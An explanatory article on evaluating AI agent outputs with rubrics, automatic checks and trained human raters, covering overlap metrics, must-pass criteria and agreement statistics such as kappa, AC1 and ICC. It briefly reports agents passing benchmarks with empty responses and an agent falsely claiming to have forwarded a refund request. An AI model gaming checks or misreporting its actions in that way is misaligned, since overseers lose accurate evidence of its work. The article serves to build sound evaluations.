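# Scoring AI agent outputs that have several acceptable answers: rubrics and trained human raters

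## Tasks with several acceptable answers and the parts of a scoring scheme

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over several steps to carry out a task. For example, it might look up an order, issue a refund and then write to the customer. Developers measure an agent by giving it tasks and scoring its outputs. When a task has one right answer, such as a date or a total, a program can compare the output with an answer key. Much of the work that companies give to agents has no usable answer key. Two engineers can write quite different test cases for the same software, and both sets may be adequate. Replies to customers, summaries of a system failure and recommendations vary in the same way. An *acceptable answer* to such a task is any output that meets all its requirements, whether or not it resembles other acceptable outputs.

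Most of the vocabulary for scoring agents comes from educational testing, where examination boards faced this problem long before agents existed. In that field, a *constructed response* is an answer that the test taker produces instead of picking it from a list. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide from the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL exams, notes that scorers usually cannot mark such answers simply right or wrong and have to rate how much skill each one shows. ETS therefore treats the quality of the scoring instructions as no less important than the quality of the questions. The guide leaves out questions with only one correct word, since a rule can score those with certainty.

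### Three replies to one customer

Consider a customer of an online shop who reports, on day 32 after delivery, that a lamp arrived damaged. The shop closes ordinary returns at 30 days but accepts damage claims for 60, and it settles a valid claim with either a refund or a replacement. The customer's claim is therefore good. Suppose the developers have put one model answer in their key: "I am sorry that your lamp arrived damaged. You reported it within 60 days, so we can refund you in full." Three agents write these replies:

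- Refund: "Sorry about the broken lamp. Damage claims stay open for 60 days, so I will send your money back today."
- Replacement: "That should not have happened. We will ship a new lamp tomorrow at no cost to replace the broken one."
- Refusal: "I am sorry that your lamp arrived damaged. You reported it after 30 days, so we cannot refund you."

The refund and the replacement are both acceptable. The refusal is polite and fluent, and it applies the wrong rule.

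Exact match is the strictest way to use a key because it passes an output only if it is identical to the model answer. All three replies fail, so the developers can't tell from the scores which agents served the customer and which one turned away a valid claim.

Word overlap gives partial credit. The simplest version counts the words that a reply shares with the model answer, calculates what fraction of each text they make up, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions, which is low if either fraction is low. The refusal has 19 words, the model answer has 21, and they share 16, so the score is 0.80. Two widely used measures also take word order into account. ROUGE-L, from research on summarisation, counts only the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU, from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises short outputs.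 In its basic form, it gives zero to a reply that shares no four-word run with the model answer.

| Reply | Acceptable? | Exact match | Shared words | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | yes | fail | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Replacement | yes | fail | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Refusal | no | fail | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

All three overlap measures rank the refusal first by a wide margin because it repeats the model answer's apology and sentence structure. Only a few words state the decision ("can" against "cannot", 60 days against 30), and the measures give them no more weight than "lamp" or "sorry". Adding a second model answer that offered a replacement would raise the replacement reply's score, but the refusal would still match the first model answer as closely as before.

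Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) measured the same fault in real systems in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, which compared automatic scores with human ratings of chatbot replies. On Twitter conversations, the best measure, a version of BLEU limited to runs of one or two words, had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. On technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Yet when the researchers split the human judges at random into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the judges had some idea in common of what makes a good reply.

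Those chatbots are long obsolete, but the measures still produce the same errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives two examples from question answering. ROUGE penalizes "elevation" as an answer to what a topographic map shows because the answer key has "relief", and it gives "23 episodes" a fairly high score when the right answer is "24 episodes". Measures that compare meanings instead of words avoid the first error but can still make the second. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking methods, warns that false content can score high on either kind of similarity.

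However, *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that plain word overlap tracked human annotation better than the alternatives it tested, with a correlation of 0.63. The task was to find errors in short highlights that a model had drawn from longer descriptions. But the study compared each highlight with its source text, and a good highlight should stay close to its source. A reply to a customer has only the policy as a source, and the refusal borrows from the policy too. Even for the highlights, negation could easily mislead the measure, as happens with "cannot".

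### What a program can check

A program can still do much of the scoring. In the lamp case, it can read the order record, confirm the delivery date, and check that a refund or a replacement order now exists. It can also check that the agent filled in required fields, such as the claim number. If the output is code, the program can run it.

These checks need nearly as much care as a model answer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend that a check on the final record allow for every state that success could produce. A check that looked only for a refund would wrongly fail the replacement reply. They also found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, which was more than an agent running on GPT-4o passed. Some of those tasks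 ask for something the airline forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An empty response passes these tasks because it leaves the record unchanged, as a correct refusal would.

One remedy is to check that the agent also replied. In a returns task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the length of the return window decides whether one item is refundable, and the customer must also have received an answer. Another remedy is for designers to fix the correct decision but leave the wording free. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer-service cases like this, most of which depend on whether the agent should approve, refuse or escalate. Checks on the text itself remain fragile. *MultiVerse* (2026) gives a do-nothing agent no credit on any of 397 tasks, but some of its text checks still reject wording that means the same as the expected wording.

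A program cannot easily judge whether a reply is true, clear and decent. One refund task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) depends on an approval from Finance that does not exist. In a wrong reply, the agent promises the refund anyway or claims to have passed the request on. The record can show that nobody sent anything to Finance, but somebody has to read the reply to notice the false claim.

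Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CXBench*, measured how much a check of the final record can miss. They ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The final record was correct in 69% of runs, but only 14% of runs also met the requirements for how the agent handled the task, such as giving a legally required notice before filing a dispute. Programs checked the order of events and the agent's permissions, and a language model judged wording. A more lenient scheme would probably show a smaller gap, because a single failed requirement, however minor, failed the whole run.

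Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) divides a refund task along similar lines. Programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within a limit and closed the ticket. A judge with written criteria decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. The guide also describes a flight-booking task in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution was better for the customer, but it failed the test as written because the people who wrote the check had not thought of that answer.

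The same division applies to code. A program can check whether a generated test case runs, but deciding whether it tests anything worth testing takes judgement.

### The parts of a scoring scheme

Developers write a *rubric* for the part that needs judgement. A rubric is the full set of criteria, with their levels, examples, weights and the rule for combining them. A *criterion* is one stated property of an output that a rater judges separately, for example "offers a remedy that the damage policy allows". A *level* is a step on a criterion's scale. Some criteria have only two levels, met and not met, while others have more. For example, the writing model in the *Glossary of Terms for Constructed Response* has six traits, including organisation, word choice and voice, each with five described levels.

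Descriptions of levels leave room for argument about what "clear" or "mostly complete" means. An *anchor* narrows that room. It is a real output with an agreed score, which raters see so that they know what a level looks like in practice. (ETS calls these exemplars or benchmarks. In other parts of testing, an "anchor item" is a question that appears on two versions of an exam so that statisticians can line up the scores.)

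A *weight* is how much a criterion counts, and the *combining rule* turns the separate judgements into a result. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes a common rule, which divides the sum of the points for the criteria an output satisfies by the total positive points available. Weights can vary with the task. *QUEST* (2026), which describes how to train research agents on synthetic tasks, includes some open-ended tasks with no single correct answer. Insight has the largest weight when such a task calls for an argument, while comprehensiveness and following instructions get more weight when it calls for a how-to guide.

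The rule for combining scores can decide whether the wrong refusal passes. *FrontierScience* (2026) grades its research questions on pass-or-fail items that add up to 10 points, and an answer needs 7 to succeed. Under the same rule for customer replies, if the correct remedy carried 3 points and tone, clarity and grammar carried the other 7, the refusal would score 7 and pass. Developers can avoid this by setting a condition that points for other qualities cannot offset. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), for example, scores replies from 1 to 5 and gives a 1 to any reply that commits a "red-line" safety violation. Anthropic lists three options: a weighted total with a threshold, a rule that every check must pass, or a mixture. For the lamp, a mixture seems the natural choice, with the correct remedy required and the manner of the reply scored by degree.

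A *rater* is a person who applies the rubric to outputs, and an automated judge is a language model that does the same. A *reference score* is the score that a panel of experts has agreed on for an output. Trainers test raters by having them score an output without seeing its reference score, then comparing the two scores. The same output can also serve as an anchor, in which case the rater sees the reference score beforehand. When scores for an output differ by more than a set amount, a senior rater resolves the difference, which is called *adjudication*.

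### Holistic scores, analytic scores and comparisons

Raters can also give a *holistic score*, which is one overall judgement of an output, instead of an *analytic score*, which is built up from judgements on several criteria. A holistic rater may still consult a rubric. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the American council for educational measurement, distinguishes the two by whether the rater scores each criterion separately before the scores are combined.

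A holistic rater who reads the refusal has to weigh its good manners against its wrong decision, and two raters can do this differently without noticing. Analytic scores make the disagreement visible. They would show full marks for tone and none for the remedy, so the developers would know what to fix. However, an output may have a merit or a fault that no criterion covers, as with the loophole in the airline policy. The separate scores are also less independent than they look, because a rater's opinion of one aspect tends to influence the others, so a rater who likes the apology may judge the handling of the policy a little more leniently.

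Both kinds of score measure an output against a standard. Alternatively, a rater can compare two outputs and pick the better one. This is often easier, and it can reveal small differences between outputs that would get the same score, but it doesn't show whether either output is good enough. The rater has to pick one even if both are acceptable, as with the refund and the replacement, or if both leave the customer with nothing, as with the polite refusal and a rude one. A shop therefore needs scores against a standard to decide whether an agent may answer customers at all. Comparisons may work better for choosing between two versions of an agent that both meet the standard.

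### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs rather than from raters or chance. Suppose one rater gives the refusal 1 out of 5 and another gives it 4. If gaps like that are common, an agent's score depends heavily on who rated its replies. Agreement statistics, which compare raters' scores for the same outputs, are part of the evidence on reliability. ETS uses the word more broadly, to include consistency across occasions and versions of a test. An agent may lack this kind of consistency too, doing well on one set of forty complaints and worse on the next.

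*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality that its users care about. A score can be consistent without being valid. Word overlap involves no rater and gives the refusal 0.80 on every run, so it is perfectly consistent, yet it ranks the one unacceptable reply first. Inconsistency between raters, however, limits validity, because scores that mostly reflect who did the scoring cannot track quality very well, whatever the rubric contains.

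ETS treats validity as a property of how a score is used, not of the test itself. A rating of tone may be a valid measure of courtesy but a poor basis for deciding which agent should handle a shop's damage claims. NCME distinguishes two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out something important, as when a rubric covers only tone and clarity and omits the remedy, or it can reflect something irrelevant, as when a reply earns credit for resembling the model answer.

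## What agreement between raters measures

To find out how much scores depend on the rater, developers have two people score the same outputs without conferring. *Raw agreement* is the share of outputs to which both give the same score. It can be high even when the raters don't read the outputs. If two raters each pass 90% of outputs at random, they will agree on 82% of them on average, because both will pass 81% and both will fail 1%.

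### Kappa and rare failures

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this kind of luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree exactly as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

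Suppose raters A and B score two sets of 100 replies as pass or fail.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 80 | 45 |
| Both fail | 5 | 40 |
| Only A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B passes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |

In the first set, A passes 90 replies and B passes 85. By chance, both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of the replies and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so chance agreement is 0.78. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. In the second set, A passes 55 and B passes 50, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

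The raters disagree on 15 replies in each set, so the whole gap comes from how common failures are. When nearly every reply passes, random scoring produces a lot of agreement, which leaves little room to do better than chance. The raters also have few chances to show they can recognise a failure. In the first set, B rejects only half of the replies that A rejects, and A rejects only a third of those that B rejects. In the second set, the figures are 89% and 80%.

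Rare failures also make kappa unstable. If A had failed two of the replies that only B failed, kappa would have risen from 0.32 to 0.44 in the first set but only from 0.70 to 0.74 in the second.

Real data show gaps at least as large. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether models produce rhetorical fallacies and reports how well raters agreed on whether a text contained any. Kappa was 0.91 for Claude's texts, about half of which contained a fallacy. It was only about 0.3 for DeepSeek and Grok, which produced a fallacy more than 99% of the time, although raters rarely disagreed outright about their texts.

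*BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical benchmark in Bangla, has an even starker case. Two raters checked its question-and-answer pairs. Each approved 95.0% of them, and they agreed on 90.4%, but kappa was −0.011. These figures imply that the raters jointly rejected only about 0.2% of the pairs, although each rejected 5%. Chance alone would have given about 0.25%. The raters therefore had essentially no agreement on which pairs were bad, and kappa reflects this, although many researchers call such results a paradox and blame the statistic. *BanTMedQA* rightly does not claim high agreement beyond chance, and it kept only pairs that both raters had approved.

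### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet proposed another correction, AC1, in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, assuming that raters guess on only some of the outputs. For two categories, the estimated share of guesses is 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average of the two raters' pass rates. Half of the guesses will agree by luck, so chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p).

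In the first set, p is 0.875 and chance agreement is about 0.22, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22), or about 0.81. In the second set, AC1 and kappa are both 0.70. The raters' agreement is therefore much higher on the second set when measured by kappa, but higher on the first when measured by AC1.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) summarises the dispute. Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things it measures are nearly all alike. AC1's formula also makes an odd assumption, that raters guess most when passes and failures are equally common, regardless of how hard the cases are.

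In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested the statistics on a task with known answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, and the researchers assembled their judgements into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings. Pairs who agree by guessing should be right as often as wrong, so the researchers estimated chance agreement as twice the rate at which pairs agreed on a wrong answer. They subtracted this from raw agreement to get the true reliability.

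Raw agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation across sessions, compared with 72% for AC1 and 31% for kappa. But raw agreement overestimated true reliability by an average of 13 percentage points, and AC1 came closest to the true level. When the split between categories went from 50–50 to 99–1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55.

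This is good evidence that careful raters can still get a low kappa. It doesn't show that AC1 is better for scoring agents, because the experiment gave agreed passes and agreed failures equal credit. A team that uses raters to catch wrong refusals cares mostly about the failures, and in the first set AC1 was 0.81 even though the raters rarely agreed on them. Developers can avoid much of the problem by publishing all four counts. They can also add known failures to the sample that both raters score, although the resulting kappa then describes that sample and not the agent's everyday replies.

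### Scores with several levels

Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts in proportion to its size. Linear weights use the number of levels between the two scores, and quadratic weights use the square of that number.

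Suppose two raters score 100 replies for tone on three levels, and each puts 30 replies on the lowest level, 40 in the middle and 30 on the highest. They agree on 64 replies, differ by one level on 32 and by two levels on 4. Plain kappa is 0.45. With linear weights, the observed disagreement is 0.32 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.40 and chance would produce 0.84, so kappa is 0.52. With quadratic weights, the observed disagreement is 0.48 and chance would produce 1.20, so kappa is 0.60.

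Quadratic weights usually give a higher kappa than linear weights because most disagreements are small. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal issues from court judgments, reports 0.64 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights for ratings of legal language. For a count of citations, however, linear weights gave the higher figure, 0.91 compared with 0.85. Quadratic weights penalize large gaps heavily, so a few large gaps can outweigh many exact matches. A reported "weighted kappa" therefore means little unless the paper names the weights, which researchers should choose before they see the results.

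*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and works with any number of raters. It also allows missing scores, which is useful because the raters on a team seldom all score every output. The analyst chooses a measure of distance between scores that suits the type of scale. With squared distances, alpha for the tone example is 0.60, the same as the quadratic kappa.

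The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, treats levels as numbers and estimates reliability directly. One version ignores a consistent difference in severity between raters, and another counts it as error. If rater A scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the raters never agree exactly but rank the replies identically. The version that ignores severity gives an ICC of 1.

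*Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses* sets out the version that counts it:

ICC = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (R − 1) × MSE + R × (MSR − MSE) / n]

Here n is the number of outputs and R the number of raters. The mean squares describe how much scores vary between outputs (MSB), between raters (MSR) and after accounting for both (MSE). For the four replies they are 3.33, 2 and 0, so the ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 1), or 0.77. The stricter version suits a shop with a fixed pass mark, since a reply that A scores 3 and B scores 4 may pass or fail depending on who reads it. The other version is enough for ranking agents whose replies all go to the same raters.

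The quadratic kappa and the stricter ICC are usually close on the same data. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, two evaluators scored AI answers, producing 324 pairs of scores. The two scores matched exactly in 91% of pairs and differed by one point in the rest. Weighted kappa was 0.827, the ICC 0.828 and plain kappa 0.804.

### Where the thresholds come from

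Researchers often describe a kappa as "moderate" or "substantial", labels that come from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. As *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary, but they recommended them as a useful guide. The cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha are also conventions. Social scientists commonly rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard the rest.

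The labels are especially misleading when people apply them to a different statistic. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder gave a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", while the same diagnoses gave an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore advises against using the Landis and Koch labels for AC1.

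How much agreement is enough depends on what the scores are for, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* argues. In *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) related levels of agreement to the size of the errors behind them. They started with 300 time measurements that three experts had made from video, then simulated 4,900 evaluators with various mixtures of steady and random error. Developers could do the same with agent scores by adding plausible rater errors to a reference set and counting how often the worse agent scores higher. This would tie an agreement threshold to the risk of ranking agents wrongly, provided that the simulated errors resemble those of real raters.

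### Splitting up the variation

A single agreement figure doesn't reveal why raters differ. *Generalizability theory* divides the variation in scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which puts all error into one term. If several raters score every reply on every criterion, there are seven components:

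| Source of variation | Example from the damaged lamp |
|---|---|
| Output | One reply is better than another overall |
| Rater | One rater scores everything lower |
| Criterion | Full marks are harder to get for the remedy than for grammar |
| Output and rater | One rater takes a particular liking to one reply |
| Output and criterion | The refusal is strong on tone and weak on the remedy |
| Rater and criterion | One rater is strict about tone but not about the remedy |
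| All three, plus chance | A rater misreads the remedy in one reply |

The remedy depends on which component is large. If raters disagree on only one criterion, its wording probably needs work. If one rater scores everything low, rewriting the criteria won't help much, but retraining that rater or adjusting their scores statistically might. The variation between outputs and criteria reflects real differences in the outputs rather than rater error, since the refusal is both polite and wrong.

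*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) analyzes human ratings of how appropriate second-language learners' responses were. The variance was 0.871 between responses, 0.145 between raters because some were more severe than others, and 0.391 from the interaction of response and rater combined with random error. Differences between responses therefore made up about 62% of the total variance, and differences in severity made up 10%. Severity doesn't affect the ranking of responses if every rater rates every response, so the reliability of one rater for ranking is 0.871 / (0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69. Averaging three raters divides the 0.391 by three and raises reliability to 0.87. Severity does affect whether a score reaches a fixed pass mark, so for that use its variance is added to the denominator, which lowers reliability to 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three.

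Analysts can add further sources of variation, such as the task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability* reviews earlier research on scoring pupils' writing, which found that scores varied appreciably with task and genre and that struggling writers needed more tasks or ratings for a reliable score. Similarly, if a shop tests an agent only on damaged lamps, even perfect agreement among raters would not show how the agent handles late deliveries.

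### Adjusting for severity

Generalizability theory estimates how much raters vary as a group. A *many-facet Rasch model* estimates the severity of each one and adjusts the scores for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write the model in this form:

log(P(level k) / P(level k − 1)) = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for level k

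The left side is the log of the odds that an output gets one level rather than the level just below. For a two-level criterion with difficulty and threshold both set to 0, a reply of quality 1 has a 73% chance of passing with a rater of severity 0 and a 50% chance with a rater of severity 1. Fitting the model means finding the quality and severity values that best explain many such scores. A 3 from a harsh rater can then indicate a better reply than a 4 from a lenient one.

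The adjustment works only if raters score some of the same outputs. If A scores every reply from one agent and B every reply from another, nobody can tell a harsh rater from a bad agent. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per output, arranged so that every group of raters shares some outputs with raters outside the group.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 15 trained raters' scores for summaries of news articles, which OpenAI had collected for a 2020 study. By raw averages, T5 ranked above the other AI systems. After adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually severe raters had scored the summaries from one of those two models.

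The reversal shows that rater severity could change which system a developer picks, but it doesn't establish that the new order is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately to each system's summaries because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so comparing quality estimates between systems is risky. The researchers call their results a proof of concept.

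The formula also assumes that a rater is equally severe about everything. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version in which all raters also share the same thresholds between levels. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish let the thresholds differ so that the model can identify a rater who avoids the ends of the scale. In Rasch's approach, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains, analysts check whether the data fit a fixed model rather than adjusting the model to fit the data. Scores from a rater who is harsh on tone and lenient on the remedy will fit badly. No single correction can repair them, but a trainer can use the misfit as a guide to where to look.

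### More raters or more outputs

Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual errors. The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts the gain:

reliability with k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. If r is 0.50, two raters give 0.67, three give 0.75 and four give 0.80. Each additional rater therefore adds less than the one before.

Khoury, Rokhshad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs*, had three evaluators rate the overall quality of 100 AI-written information sheets on children's oral conditions. The ICC was 0.236 for one evaluator and 0.481 for the average of three, exactly as the formula predicts. At that rate it would take 13 evaluators to reach 0.80, so improving the criteria or the training would be a better investment. (The researchers had earlier reported a kappa of 0.91 for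 these ratings, which they withdrew.)

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If they talk before scoring, or all learned the same mistaken rule, a larger panel will repeat the same errors.

More raters help most when the score of each single output matters, for instance when a panel sets reference scores or decides whether one risky reply may go out. To estimate an agent's average, it is usually better to score more outputs. Suppose that true quality varies between an agent's replies with a variance of 1, that rater error also has a variance of 1, and that the developers can pay for 120 ratings. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated average and the true one:

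| Replies | Raters per reply | Standard error of the agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.18 |

Rating a new reply reduces both kinds of variation, while rating an old reply again reduces only rater error. One rating per reply therefore gives the most precise average, as long as new replies are easy to obtain. If each task takes experts weeks to prepare, or only 40 incidents exist to summarise, the developers may only be able to add raters.

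Khoury and colleagues' ratings show that averages can be useful even when single scores are unreliable. Across 20 conditions, Claude's sheets averaged 4.25 out of 5 and those of Doximity, a network for clinicians, averaged 3.20, a statistically significant difference despite the low ICC. The same three people rated every sheet, which helped because their strictness affected all the platforms alike.

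When different raters score different agents, scoring more outputs doesn't remove the error caused by some raters being harsher than others. With the rater variance of 0.145 in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, one rater's scores would typically be about 0.4 points too high or too low, whether they scored 50 replies or 5,000. Spreading each agent's replies over many raters reduces this error. A sensible plan is to give most replies one rating, mix the raters across agents, and have several people score a shared subset. Developers can use the subset to measure agreement and to compare how harshly the raters score, so that they can adjust for the differences.

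### Agreement on the wrong answer

Suppose both raters of the lamp replies know about the 30-day limit for ordinary returns but not the 60-day limit for damage claims. Both will pass the polite refusal and fail the refund and the replacement, so their kappa will be 1 even though every score is wrong.

The bar-length experiment shows how often people can agree on a wrong answer even when no shared rule misleads them. On the hardest comparisons, where the two longest bars differed by one pixel, Zhao and colleagues' raters agreed 52% of the time. The reported figures imply that they agreed on the wrong bar in 19% of all pairs, which is more than a third of their agreements. When raters judge replies to customers, they may also share a preference for length or confident wording, which would make them more likely to make the same errors.

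Changing a rubric's criteria can raise agreement while making the scores less useful. Two raters will nearly always agree on whether a reply contains an apology, but they may disagree about whether it resolves the complaint. A developer who drops the second criterion will see kappa rise, although the rubric no longer covers what the customer wanted. Agreement can also stay high while a whole group of raters slowly becomes more lenient.

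To detect errors that raters share, developers need to compare their scores with a source outside the group. Reference scores from experts who know the damage policy would immediately reveal the two raters' error. If the experts share a mistake, the reference scores will contain it too, and the shop may discover it only when a customer appeals or when it audits its refunds.

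## Writing the criteria: steps and experiments

A rubric that includes the shop's 60-day limit for damage claims would keep raters from making the same mistake about it. Developers should start with real outputs to learn what else to include.

### From outputs to criteria

First, the developers collect a few dozen replies to real complaints, preferably from several agents, and check that some are bad. Then people who handle the shop's damage claims each work alone to sort the replies into acceptable and unacceptable, and write down their reasons, such as "wrong time limit", "doesn't say when the money will arrive" or "sounds annoyed".

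The developers group similar reasons and turn each group into a criterion. At least two people should do the grouping, because it takes judgement. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), two coders read people's explanations of their opinions on literary style and noted which of six criteria each explanation used. They agreed most on criteria tied to visible features, such as particular words or spellings, and less on interpretive ones such as naturalness. When both found the same criterion in an explanation, they nearly always agreed on whether it counted for or against the text.

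Each criterion should cover one property. *ICLE++* (2026), which scores essays trait by trait, had trouble with a criterion that combined several components. Some raters gave a high score if the essay fulfilled one component, while others required all of them. A criterion such as "polite and clear" would divide raters in the same way.

Next, the developers separate requirements that an output must pass from qualities they want to grade. They can test for a requirement by asking whether any amount of quality elsewhere could make up for failing it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners write criteria for a language model's outputs. One of them wanted this distinction, saying that some criteria can fail but others "must absolutely pass". In the lamp example, the remedy is a requirement, because no apology makes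 up for turning away a valid claim.

Levels should describe things a rater can point to. Raters will judge "excellent tone" by their own standards, but anyone can check whether a reply "apologises and mentions the damage". If a person will use the output, the levels can describe how much work it still needs. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) does this for translations. A score of 65–80% means the text needs light proofreading, and 45–60% means it is "usable only after substantial revision". The same idea would suit an incident summary that an engineer has to check before sending.

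The developers then add anchors, including borderline ones. In the replacement reply, "That should not have happened" expresses regret but may not be an apology. Raters will disagree about it until the experts decide whether it counts. If the experts decide it doesn't, the developers add the reply to the rubric as an anchor for the middle level, with the reason beside it.

The developers should settle the combining rule before they score any agent, since otherwise they could pick weights that favour the agent they already prefer. Two raters then pilot the rubric on new replies, without conferring, and the developers reword any criterion the raters disagree on. If the raters agree on a score that the experts find absurd, a criterion is probably missing. For example, a reply in the pilot might grant the refund but wrongly tell the customer that damage claims close after 30 days. The reply passes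 because the remedy is right. The developers would then add a second must-pass requirement, that the reply makes no false statement about the policy, and have the raters score the pilot replies again. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, similarly piloted a scheme for marking translation errors, then added a category for passages too garbled for a rater to pick out individual errors.

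### Weights and must-pass rules

Before the pilot, the rubric for the lamp might look like this, with scores for the three replies. A program separately confirms that the promised refund or replacement order exists.

| Criterion | Levels | Refund | Replacement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | 2: offers a refund or a replacement, as the policy requires for damage reported within 60 days; 0: offers neither | 2 | 2 | 0 |
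| Acknowledgement | 2: apologises and mentions the damage; 1: does one of these; 0: does neither | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reason | 2: names the time limit it applies; 1: mentions a policy but no limit; 0: gives no reason | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Decision | 2: states the decision and when it takes effect; 1: states only the decision; 0: leaves the decision unclear | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Language | 2: no errors; 1: errors that leave the meaning clear; 0: errors that obscure it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
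| Total out of 10 | | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Equal weights, pass mark 7 | | pass | pass | pass |
| Remedy required, plus 4 of the other 8 points | | pass | pass | fail |

With equal weights, the wrongful refusal ties with the replacement and passes. It gets full marks for its reason because it names a time limit, and the remedy criterion already covers the mistake of applying the wrong limit. Under the must-pass rule, the refusal fails, even though it scores 7 points on the other criteria and the replacement scores 5.

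Developers could instead give the remedy more weight. A reply that fails one criterion can still get full points on the others, so a weighted average is certain to reject it only if that criterion's share of the weight is greater than one minus the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70%, the remedy would need more than 30% of the weight. Three essential criteria would need more than 90% in total, leaving less than 10% for tone, clarity and anything else, and four would need more than 120%, which is impossible.

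Each must-pass criterion also gives raters another chance to reject a good reply by mistake. If raters wrongly fail a good reply on each of five required criteria 5% of the time, independently, they will reject 23% of good replies. The list of required criteria should therefore be short. A must-pass rule also doesn't correct a rater who misjudges the remedy, so the criterion includes the 60-day limit.

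There is little direct evidence on must-pass rules. The closest is from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an automated judge reads two answers and picks the better one. In one case, a human-written rubric required complete code that the user could paste in. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but still preferred that answer for its explanation. In another case, both answers failed a requirement, and the judge chose between them by counting how many rubric items each satisfied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that marking which constraints are binding could help. Human raters may make the same trade-offs when the rubric doesn't forbid them, but these cases don't show how often.

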